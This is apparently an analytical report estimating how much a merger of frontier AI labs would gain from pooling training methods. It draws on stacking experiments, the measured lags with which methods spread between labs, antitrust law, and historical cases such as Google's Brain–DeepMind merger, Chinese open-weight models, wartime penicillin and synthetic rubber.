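Two methods may remove the same inefficiency. Suppose 40% of the compute in a training run goes to text that teaches the model nothing, and two labs each have a filter that removes all of it. Each filter alone gives a 1.67x gain in effective compute. Using both still gives 1.67x, rather than the 2.8x expected from multiplying the two gains.

Zhao and colleagues found what looks like a milder case. QK-Norm, which rescales the quantities that attention compares, and Selective Attention, which lets a model ignore distracting words, each added about half a point at 1.2 billion weights, but only 0.2 together. At 3 billion weights, they added 1.4 and 1.1 points separately but only 1.2 together. QK-Norm combined better with GeGLU, an activation function in a different part of the network, and the pair added 1.7 points at 3 billion weights. This fits the idea that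 changes to different parts add up better, but they trained most of these models only once, and some of the differences are close in size to the noise.

A method may also depend on particular chips, data or surrounding code. Several of the speedrun's engineering gains come from code written for Nvidia's GPUs, and that code would not help on Google's TPUs, the chips Narang and colleagues used for their tests. If a merged programme owned both kinds, a 1.25x speed-up that worked on half its chips would raise its total output by 12.5%. Narang and colleagues also had to switch optimisers for two variants that did badly with the usual one. Dependence on data is easier to fix in a merger, because the data can move along with the method.

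Some methods fade or fail as models grow. HybridNorm, which normalises before attention but after the feed-forward layer, was the second-best change in the Tencent study at 1.2 billion weights. At 3 billion, training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three attempts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a known problem in which normalising late lets the signal's variance grow with each added layer. The seven other promising changes they tried at both sizes still helped at 3 billion, but their ranking changed, and the best at the smaller size came sixth. Small tests therefore seem better at showing whether a method helps than how much. This is a difficulty for a merged programme, because its models would be larger than any its members had trained.

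None of these experiments tests reinforcement-learning recipes in combination. Those recipes may stack better or worse than changes to the network.

### What it costs to find and check a method

Finding a method often takes little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and in DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute behind the experiments in the original papers. The Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, a ten-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 3. Nine needed almost no compute because they only do the same mathematics more efficiently. About half would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or with eight H100s.

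The compute needed to find a typical innovation is rising by about 2.5x a year. If that continues, it will reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, still less than 1% of the compute used to train Grok 3. Because discovery takes so little compute, several labs are more likely to find the same methods independently, which would leave less to pool. The exceptions would be methods whose benefits only appear at large scale.

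Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and most of the work of confirming that a method still works at scale, which he says may often take much more compute than the original research. They also exclude post-training and everything that closed labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind developed without publishing. This omitted work is what matters for a merger, because the members' pooled records would save it.

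The merged programme would still have to test how the improvements combine. Ten improvements make 45 pairs, and a single machine could test them all in a month at the scale of the Tencent study, where one run took 16 hours on eight chips. Repeating those tests near frontier scale would use up much of the compute the merger was meant to free, so the programme would probably test only the most promising combinations and leave some of its members' methods unused.

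## How quickly rival labs already learn each other's methods

A merged programme gains nothing from a rival's method that the leading lab already has, however well the two labs' methods combine. Rival labs learn from one another all the time, and the faster they learn, the lower the ceiling derived earlier on the gain from pooling. Outsiders have measured how quickly only a few methods spread. Most were methods that users could see at work in a finished product, which probably spread fastest.

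### How methods travel

Staff who change employers probably spread the most knowledge of methods between labs. In the summer of 2025, Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for its Superintelligence Labs, reportedly offering some of them $100 million or more. A researcher who moves can't lawfully take files but remembers which ideas worked, which failed and roughly what settings to start from. The new employer doesn't have to repeat the failed experiments, which Barnett's compute figures for published innovations leave out.

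Rivals need time to adopt a method even when a published paper describes it in full. The Muon optimiser set its first NanoGPT speedrun record in October 2024, with open code. About nine months later, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a very large model trained with Muon. A merger would not have removed that delay, because the method was already public. Part of any lag is time spent testing a method at scale, and a merged programme would need much of that time too.

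A released model can also reveal part of its design. When OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, anyone could see the layout of the network and how few bits it used to store most of its weights. The weights don't show the training data or the reinforcement-learning environments. If a model is closed, rivals can study only its answers, speed and price.

A lab can distill a rival's model from the model's answers alone. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A developer that trains on such exchanges copies some of Claude's abilities without learning how Anthropic produced them. Two labs' models can therefore perform alike after distillation even though the labs use different methods, and the labs would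 still have those methods to pool if they merged.

Labs also find the same things independently. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI both described reasoning models that they had trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers, without the elaborate search procedures that many outsiders had expected. Neither could have learned this from the other's paper. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced within days of each other that their experimental models had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The equal scores make it less likely that either lab held a large secret advantage in mathematics, though their methods may have differed.

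Espionage is the hardest channel to observe. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and trade-secret theft. He had copied thousands of pages about the chips and software in Google's AI datacenters while planning a business in China. A theft like this gives foreign rivals knowledge held by a merged American programme, but it doesn't increase the overlap in what American labs know. It affects how long the programme could keep its advantage more than how much it would gain from pooling.

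### Measured lags

Epoch AI has measured how long the best open-weight models (those with published weights) take to match the best closed models on a combined index of tests. The lag averaged about three months from 2023 to 2025 and has been about four months since January 2026.

These figures measure the spread of capability, and methods may spread faster or slower. The measured lag may be too short because it starts when a closed lab releases a model, well after the lab had the new methods, and because open-weight developers can use distillation. But the lag also includes the follower's own training run, and followers usually have less compute, which delays them even if they know everything the leader knows. Subtracting the three months that Epoch AI takes as a plausible training time would leave a lag of a month or less, which is hard to believe of labs that guard their methods. The follower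 may also have reached the same score by a different route, in which case neither lab has the other's method.

A more basic problem is that the open-weight lag measures how fast followers catch up with the leader, while the pooling gain depends on how fast the leader learns what its rivals have found. Open-weight developers often publish their methods as well as their weights, so the leader can learn from them almost at once. The methods it might lack are mostly those of other closed labs, and OpenAI and Google rarely say which of their methods came from other labs. Any estimate therefore has to assume that the leader learns its rivals' secrets about as fast as they learn its own.

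The spread of reasoning models is better evidence because it involves a single method. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first widely available model trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Developer | First reasoning model | Release | Months after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 2.3 |
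| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 3.2 |
| xAI | Grok 3 (Think) | 17 February 2025 | 5.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 |

The first of these were previews, and DeepSeek's full R1 model came out in January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview. The lags also include the time each rival spent training after it settled on the method, though that may have been less than three months because a reasoning model starts from an already pre-trained model.

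OpenAI made its rivals' task easier by publishing charts with the o1 announcement that showed the model's scores rising steadily with the compute spent on reinforcement learning and with the time the model spent thinking. Rivals could see that the approach worked and scaled, although OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. Rivals get no such signal from a better data filter or optimiser, because users can't tell that the lab has one.

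The lag is longer if counted from OpenAI's own work rather than from the release. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI staff thought a project called Q*, which could then solve school-level mathematics problems, might be a breakthrough. In July 2024 it reported that the project, renamed Strawberry, was meant to give OpenAI's models advanced reasoning. Rivals released their own reasoning models 12 to 15 months after the first report. That count probably overstates the lag, since rivals could not have put an early prototype straight into a product. The true lag for reasoning is probably between this count and the one from the release, and most of it came before the release, while the work was still secret.

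The lag is similar in other industries. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its development. Processes leaked somewhat more slowly than products, since firms sell their products but use their processes in-house.

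Training methods are processes in this sense, so a lag of about a year would be unsurprising. But Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, and using it takes longer. In an earlier study of 48 product innovations, he and two colleagues found that imitating a product took about 70% as long as developing the original. AI labs probably learn faster than Mansfield's firms did, because they are few and often close together, and their staff move between them. They can also test many ideas in days on a small model, whereas a chemical firm might have had to build a pilot plant.

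### What the secrets are like

Amodei's account of Anthropic's secrets has shifted. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, he said many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and that spies may be succeeding in stealing them, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets*, which reproduces a TechCrunch report. He was asking for government help with security, so he had a reason to stress that the secrets were valuable and easy to steal.

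A few months later, John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, repeated the remark to Amodei on his podcast Cheeky Pint. Amodei agreed that some secrets are like that but put more weight on "know-how and ability to build complex objects". He said that simple ideas, such as a small change to the Transformer, tend to become known or be discovered independently before long, and that methods that are hard or tedious to implement belong to whole teams and are harder to leak. This answer also suited him, since Collison had asked how a lab can keep a commercial lead when its staff can leave.

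Dario Amodei emphasized compute in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He repeated a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017, that clever techniques matter very little compared with a few inputs: raw compute, the quantity and quality of data, the length of training, an objective that scales, and numerical stability. When Patel said that very few technologies spread as fast as AI algorithms, Amodei replied that coding was moving fast but some aspects of AI research were not. It isn't clear whether he meant the spread of research methods or research itself.

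The hypothesis seems to conflict with Amodei's own 2025 guess that methods improve about 4x a year. The two are compatible if he meant that progress needs no fundamentally new method, but that labs still find many ways to use their compute better. His list also includes good data and numerical stability, and labs keep secrets about both.

Others think secrets barely matter. According to a forum post, *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, competitors can copy any of OpenAI's algorithms within 6 to 12 months, and large companies can easily take whatever smaller ones invent. The post offers no evidence for either claim. One reply adds that the basic components are probably public already but the exact settings may still be hard to find, which is close to Amodei's point about know-how.

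Even if labs learn each other's methods within 6 to 12 months, pooling could still raise effective compute by up to 1.7x to 3x, if methods improve 3x a year. Pooling would bring close to no gain only if copying took a few weeks or less.

The $100 million figure also supports a smaller gain than it seems to. By Betker's rule, a multiplier is worth roughly the chips it replaces, so a lab spending $1 billion on compute would value a 1.1x improvement at $100 million. For a lab spending $10 billion, the same sum would buy only a 1.01x improvement. Amodei used $1 billion and $10 billion as the costs of training a model in 2024 and 2025 in a deliberately simplified example on Cheeky Pint. Matching a 4.5x gain from chips would take about sixteen secrets worth 1.1x each, and only if the leader lacked all of them and their gains multiplied in full. Amodei may have meant something else by the $100 million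 figure, such as what a secret cost to find.

The case for a large pooling gain is strongest if Amodei's mid-2025 view is right. A secret that is a few lines of code is easy to combine with a partner's methods, but one departing engineer can carry it in memory, so the leading lab probably lacks only its rivals' recent secrets of this kind. Know-how spread across a team leaks slowly, so more of it can build up at each lab. Only a merger would move the whole team along with its code and records. The gain would arrive slowly, since the teams would first have to make their systems work together.

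Yet labs' know-how may overlap a great deal even if none of it leaks. Every frontier lab has had to learn how to keep tens of thousands of chips running and how to recover a training run that breaks down. If they have all solved the same engineering problems separately, a merger would give the leader other labs' solutions to problems it has already solved.

### Secrecy rules and the courts

Labs slow the spread of methods mainly by limiting who knows them and retaining those people. On Cheeky Pint, Amodei compared Anthropic's rules with those of an intelligence agency, where people learn only what they need to know. He also claimed that Anthropic had the highest staff retention of any AI company, but admitted that "there's still leakage".

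Employment contracts do less to keep methods secret than in most places because OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, where the law voids almost all agreements that stop an employee from joining a competitor. Britain allows some of these agreements, and Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to non-competes of up to a year while continuing to pay them. Presumably DeepMind would not pay a researcher to stay idle for a year if what the researcher knew were worthless after three months. This is indirect evidence for a lag longer than Epoch AI's, although the agreements also deprive rivals of a skilled worker.

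Companies are turning to trade-secret lawsuits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal protections for AI technology, according to lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. In the most relevant case so far, xAI sued OpenAI, claiming in September 2025 that former employees had taken confidential information, including source code for its Grok chatbot, to new jobs there. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, let xAI revise it, and dismissed it permanently on 15 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced one engineer, Xuechen Li, to misappropriate secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

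The judge held that asking job candidates about their previous work does not amount to inducing them to reveal trade secrets, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge*. Recruiters can still ask engineers what they worked on, and the answers may shorten the lag by showing a rival which ideas are worth trying. xAI has sued Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

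Courts can do more when a company claims that specific devices or documents went missing. Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026 over consumer hardware, alleging among other things that OpenAI staff had used a stolen Apple laptop. OpenAI denies wrongdoing, but in October it agreed not to use the disputed secrets (Larson, *OpenAI accuses Apple of trade secret theft, unfair hiring restrictions*). In November OpenAI countersued, accusing Apple of the same kind of theft through an employee who worked at OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*). The case doesn't involve training methods, but it fits a general pattern in which the law protects files better than what employees remember, and doesn't prevent independent discovery or analysis of a lawfully obtained product.

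### Antitrust law and the exemption debate

Labs could also share methods deliberately. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat price-fixing and bare agreements to limit output as illegal regardless of their actual effects. They judge most other cooperation under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms.

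The debate in autumn 2026 was mostly about slowing down. On 12 September, Amodei called for frontier labs in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on development. He acknowledged this might require government mediation or antitrust waivers. An agreement among competitors to slow development looks like a limit on output, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns that if a court saw it that way, a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. The firm says a court would take a very different view of labs investing jointly in safety research while each sets its own development schedule.

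AI companies then asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that incumbents would use it to keep out competitors. His predecessor, Lina Khan, said that existing law has no exemption for AI.

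Justice Department officials, past and present, saw more room for cooperation within existing law. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of its antitrust division, argued that legitimate cooperation on safety doesn't need an exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, invited the labs to bring him specific concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects these remarks. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) went further and called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

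Most of the antitrust experts whose anonymous answers appear in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected an exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One noted that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies are allowed to weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case about engineers who agreed not to bid against each other on price.

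The labs also face private lawsuits, which agency guidance can't prevent. One suit already alleges that leading developers coordinated to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

### Sharing safety findings and sharing methods

In a 2014 policy statement, the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies are unlikely to break antitrust law by exchanging technical details of cyberattacks, such as the signatures that identify them and the defences that work. According to an article on Mondaq, similar reasoning applies to AI labs that share incident reports, defensive techniques and information about model vulnerabilities and malicious uses. The article describes discussions of model capabilities, training investment and release dates as legally riskier, because companies compete on those.

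A training method is technical information, and sharing it would normally let every lab build better models, which is the opposite of limiting output. But labs also compete by having better methods than their rivals, and Gan's model suggests that labs that share everything have less reason to do research. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to a genuine joint research project. The greater danger may come from what else the labs discuss, such as how much compute each plans to use and when each plans to release a model.

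The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, passed in 1984 and extended to joint production in 1993, requires courts to judge qualifying joint research and production ventures by the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, anyone who later wins an antitrust suit against them can recover only actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. The Act gives no immunity, and Holland & Knight describes its protection for agreements to slow development as only partial.

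The Act covers the exchange of research information but generally excludes agreements that require members to share inventions made outside the venture. It therefore seems better suited to labs developing new methods together than to labs sharing secrets they already hold. Under the Act, the one-time gain from pooling existing methods would be legally riskier than the faster progress that might follow. Unless Congress or the government arranged a way around it, a complete merger would fall under the Clayton Act, which prohibits acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition.

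Safety findings are also hard to separate from training methods in practice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences between its answers, began partly as safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind and later became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. Labs that shared only safety findings might still pass on some useful methods, and a lab might hold back safety findings to protect its methods.

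Amodei's proposal could also create a new way for methods to spread between labs. It would first place independent evaluators inside each lab, with access to training processes similar to an employee's. If one organisation worked inside several labs, its staff would see methods that the labs hide from one another, though confidentiality agreements would presumably forbid sharing them.

### The measured lags as a limit on the pooling gain

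The table gives the ceiling, g^T, for each lag T (in years) at three of the yearly rates g from the trend studies.

| Evidence for the lag | Lag in months | Limit at 3x a year | Limit at 6x a year | Limit at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, counted from o1-preview | 2.3–5.4 | 1.2–1.6x | 1.4–2.2x | 1.6–2.8x |
| Epoch AI's open-weight lag | 3–4 | 1.3–1.4x | 1.6–1.8x | 1.8–2.2x |
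| The forum post's claim | 6–12 | 1.7–3.0x | 2.4–6.0x | 3.2–10x |
| Mansfield's survey | about 12 | 3.0x | 6.0x | 10x |
| Reasoning models, counted from the first report of Q* | 12–15 | 3.0–3.9x | 6.0–9.4x | 10–18x |

Most of this evidence fits a lag of 3 to 12 months. That lag limits the gain from pooling to 1.3x to 3x if methods improve 3x a year, and to 1.8x to 10x if they improve 10x a year. Shorter lags deserve more weight for methods that are visible in a product, and longer ones for methods that stay inside a lab.

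These limits assume that the leader made none of the recent discoveries. If it made half of the progress, on a log scale, the ranges shrink to 1.1–1.7x for progress of 3x a year and 1.3–3.2x for 10x a year. The 10x rate probably includes some gains from larger training runs, which would not be a separate benefit of pooling methods, so the top of its range is unlikely.

Methods that never spread would add to these figures. If a tenth of all progress stayed permanently with the labs that made it, and the leader had made half of that tenth too, then after five years of progress at 3x a year the leader would lack a further 1.3x. The range for the pooling gain at that rate would rise from 1.1–1.7x to about 1.5–2.3x. A tenth is only an illustration, because outsiders can't time the spread of a method that never leaves its lab. With or without such secrets, the measured lags suggest a pooling gain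 of between 1.1x and about 3x.

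## Cases in which rivals combined their methods

No two separately owned frontier labs seem to have merged, so nobody has directly measured the gain from pooling. The closest cases are Google's merger of its two AI groups, Chinese developers that build on one another's papers, and two wartime programmes in which American companies shared technical secrets. In each case the equipment, money or staff changed along with the methods, so the cases are better evidence of how long combining methods takes and what it costs than of how large the gain is.

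### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google had two leading AI research groups for nine years. It started Google Brain in California in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London company, in 2014. On 20 April 2023 it merged them to keep from falling behind in AI (Alba and Love, 2023). Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, expected one focused team, "backed by the computational resources of Google", to make faster progress.

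In Latent Space's podcast interview *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Brain co-founder Jeff Dean says that before the merger, some people in Brain were working on language models, while others in Brain and Google Research worked on models that handle images as well as text. DeepMind had its own projects of both kinds, Chinchilla and Flamingo. Dean wrote a one-page memo arguing that it was stupid to split Google's computing power and best people among so many efforts, and that the teams should train one model together. He named the result Gemini, after the twins.

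Dean also thought that the best ideas were split among teams that weren't really collaborating, according to The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, an edited transcript of a Google video with four of the project's leaders. Combining those ideas is a gain from pooling methods, but Dean says the split in compute also needed fixing. Oriol Vinyals, who came from DeepMind, remembers being excited to get so much compute.

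Google announced Gemini 1.0 in December 2023, seven and a half months after the merger. Vinyals dates the start of the project to early 2023, so the joint work probably began before the merger. Google's headline result for the largest version, Gemini Ultra, was 90.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But Ultra reached 90.0% with a special procedure that compared 32 attempts at each question, and it scored 83.7% with the standard one. The merged lab had therefore roughly caught up with a model OpenAI had released nine months earlier.

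It is impossible to say how much of this came from combining methods, because compute grew so much at the same time. Epoch AI estimates that Google used about 7 × 10^24 FLOP for PaLM 2, Brain's last large language model, and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini Ultra, a sevenfold increase in seven months. If methods everywhere were improving 3x a year, Google would have gained another 1.9x without any merger, for a total gain in effective compute of about 13x. A further 1.5x or 2x from pooling would be smaller than the uncertainty in the compute estimates, since Google disclosed neither figure.

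Some of the sevenfold increase resulted from the merger. One of the podcast's hosts recalled that Brain used to give every researcher a quota of compute, while OpenAI bet everything on one model, and Dean somewhat agreed with the comparison. Google could have ended the quotas without the merger. Google co-founder Sergey Brin came back from retirement and was in the office several days a week in 2023, according to Fortune (2026), and he later worked on Gemini himself.

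The two groups probably had less to learn from each other than two rival companies would. DeepMind had published its Chinchilla rule in 2022, and Brain had already applied much the same rule to PaLM 2. Both groups trained on Google's TPU chips and used JAX, a programming framework developed at Google. Several of the project's leaders were also old colleagues. Dean had shared an office with Noam Shazeer, another leader, for more than three years, and had gone through DeepMind's code with Koray Kavukcuoglu of DeepMind when Google was deciding whether to buy the company.

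Merging Google Brain and DeepMind was still hard. The Information's *How Google is Planning to Beat OpenAI* reported in 2023 that the teams had "distinct cultures and code" and had to settle differences over everything from remote work to programming. Jeff Dean says collaboration is never easy between large teams eight time zones apart, in London and California, but he thinks the merged team handled it well.

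The merged lab's later record is mixed. Its Gemini 3 outperformed every rival's model in late 2025 and prompted OpenAI to declare an internal "code red". *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Gemini 3.5 Pro had missed three release dates by August 2026, though a Google spokesperson said the model was in testing. Demis Hassabis, the head of the merged lab, gave up day-to-day control that month. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist* reported that on the same day Dean said he was leaving to found a company, Discovery Loop, with Vinyals and two other Google researchers. Shazeer had gone to OpenAI in June, so Kavukcuoglu is the only one of the four leaders in the transcript who remains.

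Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding. One told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 the company was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. A single lab tends to have a single list of priorities, so if Brain and DeepMind had stayed separate, one of them might have bet on coding. That is speculation, though, and the merged lab had produced Gemini 3 only months earlier.

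### Chinese labs that pool by publishing

Several Chinese developers publish their models' weights and detailed reports on how they trained them, so each can use what the others have found. For example, Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, combined methods from three groups.

Moonshot based K2's network design on DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek had released the previous December. K2 uses DeepSeek's version of attention, which compresses what the model stores about earlier words to save memory. It also uses DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, in which 8 experts (small sub-networks) are active in each layer for any one word. Liu Shaowei, a Moonshot engineer, explained on the Chinese website Zhihu that the team had tried other designs and found none that clearly beat DeepSeek's. So they kept it and changed a few of the numbers. K2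 has 384 experts in each layer, compared with 256 in DeepSeek-V3. It also has half as many attention heads, so it needs less compute to run on long texts.

The Muon optimiser came from Keller Jordan's NanoGPT speedrun. It computes the update for a whole matrix of weights at once, whereas AdamW, the usual optimiser, adjusts each weight separately. Moonshot adapted Muon for larger models and reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) that it needed about 52% of the compute AdamW needed to reach the same loss, a compute multiplier of 1.9x. They measured this on models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

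When Moonshot scaled Muon up to a medium-sized model, some attention scores grew without limit and training became unstable. The company's engineers wrote a fix that shrinks the matrices responsible whenever those scores pass a threshold. They report that with this fix they trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in the loss. The repair took up part of the nine months between Muon's first speedrun record and K2's release. A merged programme should expect to make similar repairs to many of the methods it inherits.

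*Kimi K2: Open Agentic Intelligence* (Moonshot AI, 2025) gives one other compute multiplier. Using 384 experts instead of 256 cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.15. Multiplied by the gain from Muon, this gives K2 a 2.2x advantage over DeepSeek-V3's recipe. But Moonshot did not test the combined gain by training the same large model with DeepSeek's complete recipe, and the stacking experiments suggest that 2.2x, a product of separate measurements, is likely too high.

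The finished models allow a rough check of the 2.2x gain, because Moonshot and DeepSeek used almost the same amount of compute. K2 has 32 billion active weights, which gives about 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, and DeepSeek-V3's 37 billion active weights and 14.8 trillion training tokens give 3.3 × 10^24. By the slope Mertens and colleagues estimated, a 2.2x gain should raise an MMLU-Pro score of 81% to about 85%. K2 scored 81.1%, and DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3 scored 81.2%.

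K2 scored 65.8% against 38.8% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can repair real software. That lead probably has more to do with K2's later training, in which Moonshot had it practise using tools on many artificial tasks, than with anything it borrowed. The comparison also can't show that the pooled methods failed to help on MMLU-Pro, since the two companies used different data and later training.

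Borrowing of this kind has continued. Zhipu AI's GLM-5, released in February 2026, uses a compute-saving form of attention that DeepSeek had published less than five months earlier. For a merger of American labs, the main lesson is that methods from different sources can stack, since those from an independent researcher, DeepSeek and Moonshot all worked together in one very large model. The example is weak evidence of how much the leading lab would gain, because OpenAI and Google can read the same papers.

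### Penicillin

Penicillin is the best-known case of rival companies sharing secrets in an emergency. By 1941 Howard Florey's team at Oxford University had shown that the drug cured infections in people, but could make only tiny amounts. Florey and his colleague Norman Heatley took the mould to the United States that summer. In October A. N. Richards, who headed the government's Committee on Medical Research, began bringing together the drug companies Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle. Each was to continue its own research and report the results to the committee, which could pass them on if the company agreed.

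Merck and Squibb signed an agreement to exchange their penicillin findings in February 1942, and Pfizer joined in September. Four companies in the Midwest formed a separate group, so the industry never had a single pool. Much of what the companies shared came from a government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, where researchers had found that corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, raised the yield about tenfold. They later found a much more productive mould on a cantaloupe from a local market.

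American penicillin output rose more than 300-fold in two years, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1.663 trillion in 1944 and more than 6.8 trillion in 1945, according to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin* (1999). Most of the increase came after the War Production Board took charge in 1943, selected about 20 companies and gave them priority for scarce materials.

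Penicillin output depended on the yield per tank and the number of tanks, much as effective compute depends on methods and chips. Both grew quickly, and the increase in tanks depended on know-how that Pfizer already had. The firm had been making citric acid by fermentation since around 1920 and had learned to grow moulds throughout a deep, aerated tank instead of only on the surface. It opened a large deep-tank penicillin plant in Brooklyn in March 1944.

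In *Rethinking Antibiotic Research and Development* (2013), the historian of medicine Roswell Quinn credits the success of the wartime penicillin programme to government stewardship, cooperation among companies and the open exchange of scientific information. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, argued in *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945) that the war's medical advances were possible only because scientists had already built up a backlog of basic research. On his view, wartime cooperation turned existing discoveries into products and did little to produce new ones.

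The wartime search for a way to make penicillin chemically, without mould, supports Bush. John Swann's *The Search for Synthetic Penicillin during World War II* (1983) describes how more than a thousand chemists in 39 British and American laboratories shared their results. Sharing helped most where somebody already had a method that worked, and these chemists had none. They worked out much of the molecule's chemistry but found no practical way to make it, and John Sheehan of MIT completed the first full synthesis only in 1957.

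### Synthetic rubber

Japan's advance through South-East Asia cut off about 90% of America's natural rubber supply. On 19 December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, Standard Oil of New Jersey and the four largest tyre makers (Firestone, Goodrich, Goodyear and US Rubber) agreed to share patents and information under a government agency, the Rubber Reserve Company. By the following March they had settled on a common recipe for a general-purpose synthetic rubber called GR-S, made from butadiene and styrene.

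Firestone produced its first bale in April 1942, Goodyear in May, US Rubber in September and Goodrich in November. All four used the same recipe, so the seven-month spread came from building and running the plants. Production of general-purpose synthetic rubber rose from 231 tons in all of 1941 to about 70,000 tons a month in 1945, according to the American Chemical Society's *United States Synthetic Rubber Program, 1939–1945* (1998). The government paid about $700 million for the plants and leased them to the companies, so here too the companies got pooled methods and a great deal of equipment at the same time.

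The recipe was mostly German. The chemical company IG Farben had invented this type of rubber around 1929, and Standard Oil held the American rights through earlier dealings with the firm. The agreement therefore gave four tyre makers a method that already worked, which is closer to adopting the best lab's recipe than to combining everyone's discoveries.

The government paid for plants that made butadiene, the main ingredient, from petroleum and for others that made it from grain alcohol. The petroleum plants were slow to start, and the alcohol plants supplied most of the butadiene in the critical years. If the planners had chosen only the method that looked cheapest, there would have been too little butadiene for the pooled recipe.

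Historians mostly accept that the agreement sped up production, but disagree about the value of the joint research that continued for a decade after the war. Participants were proud of that research, which helped to produce "cold rubber", a tougher material for tyres, in the late 1940s. The economist Robert Solo argued in *Research and Development in the Synthetic Rubber Industry* (1954) that companies had little reason to put their best ideas into a pool open to their competitors. In *The American Synthetic Rubber Research Program* (1989), Peter Morris gives the programme more credit for advancing polymer science than for developing new rubbers. A private venture between Goodrich and Gulf Oil made the first close copy of natural rubber in 1954, using catalysts discovered in Germany.

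Peacetime evidence supports Solo's concern about incentives. Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, studied the pool that the leading American sewing-machine makers ran from 1856 to 1877. Patenting by both members and outsiders fell while the pool existed and recovered only after it ended. Independent labs that pooled their methods by agreement would face the same incentive problem.

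### What it costs to combine

All of these cases involved difficulties that the formula for a union leaves out, and a merger of AI labs would probably face more of them. One is that know-how is hard to transfer. The tyre makers could agree on a recipe in three months because it fitted on a page, but nobody could write down Pfizer's experience with deep tanks as easily. If the most valuable secrets at AI labs are know-how like Pfizer's, as Amodei suggested, a merged programme would be slow to use them. Even at Google, where the two groups had a common owner, engineers were still arguing in 2026 about whether power was moving from London to California. Google denies that it was.

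Differences between chips would also reduce the gain from pooling, because code written for one kind may not help on another. Google DeepMind trains on Google's TPUs; OpenAI, Meta and xAI train mostly on Nvidia's GPUs; and Anthropic uses both, along with Amazon's Trainium chips. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google DeepMind used about a quarter of the five largest labs' computing capacity, so a speed-up that works only on Nvidia's chips would not help on at least that share of the merged programme's hardware.

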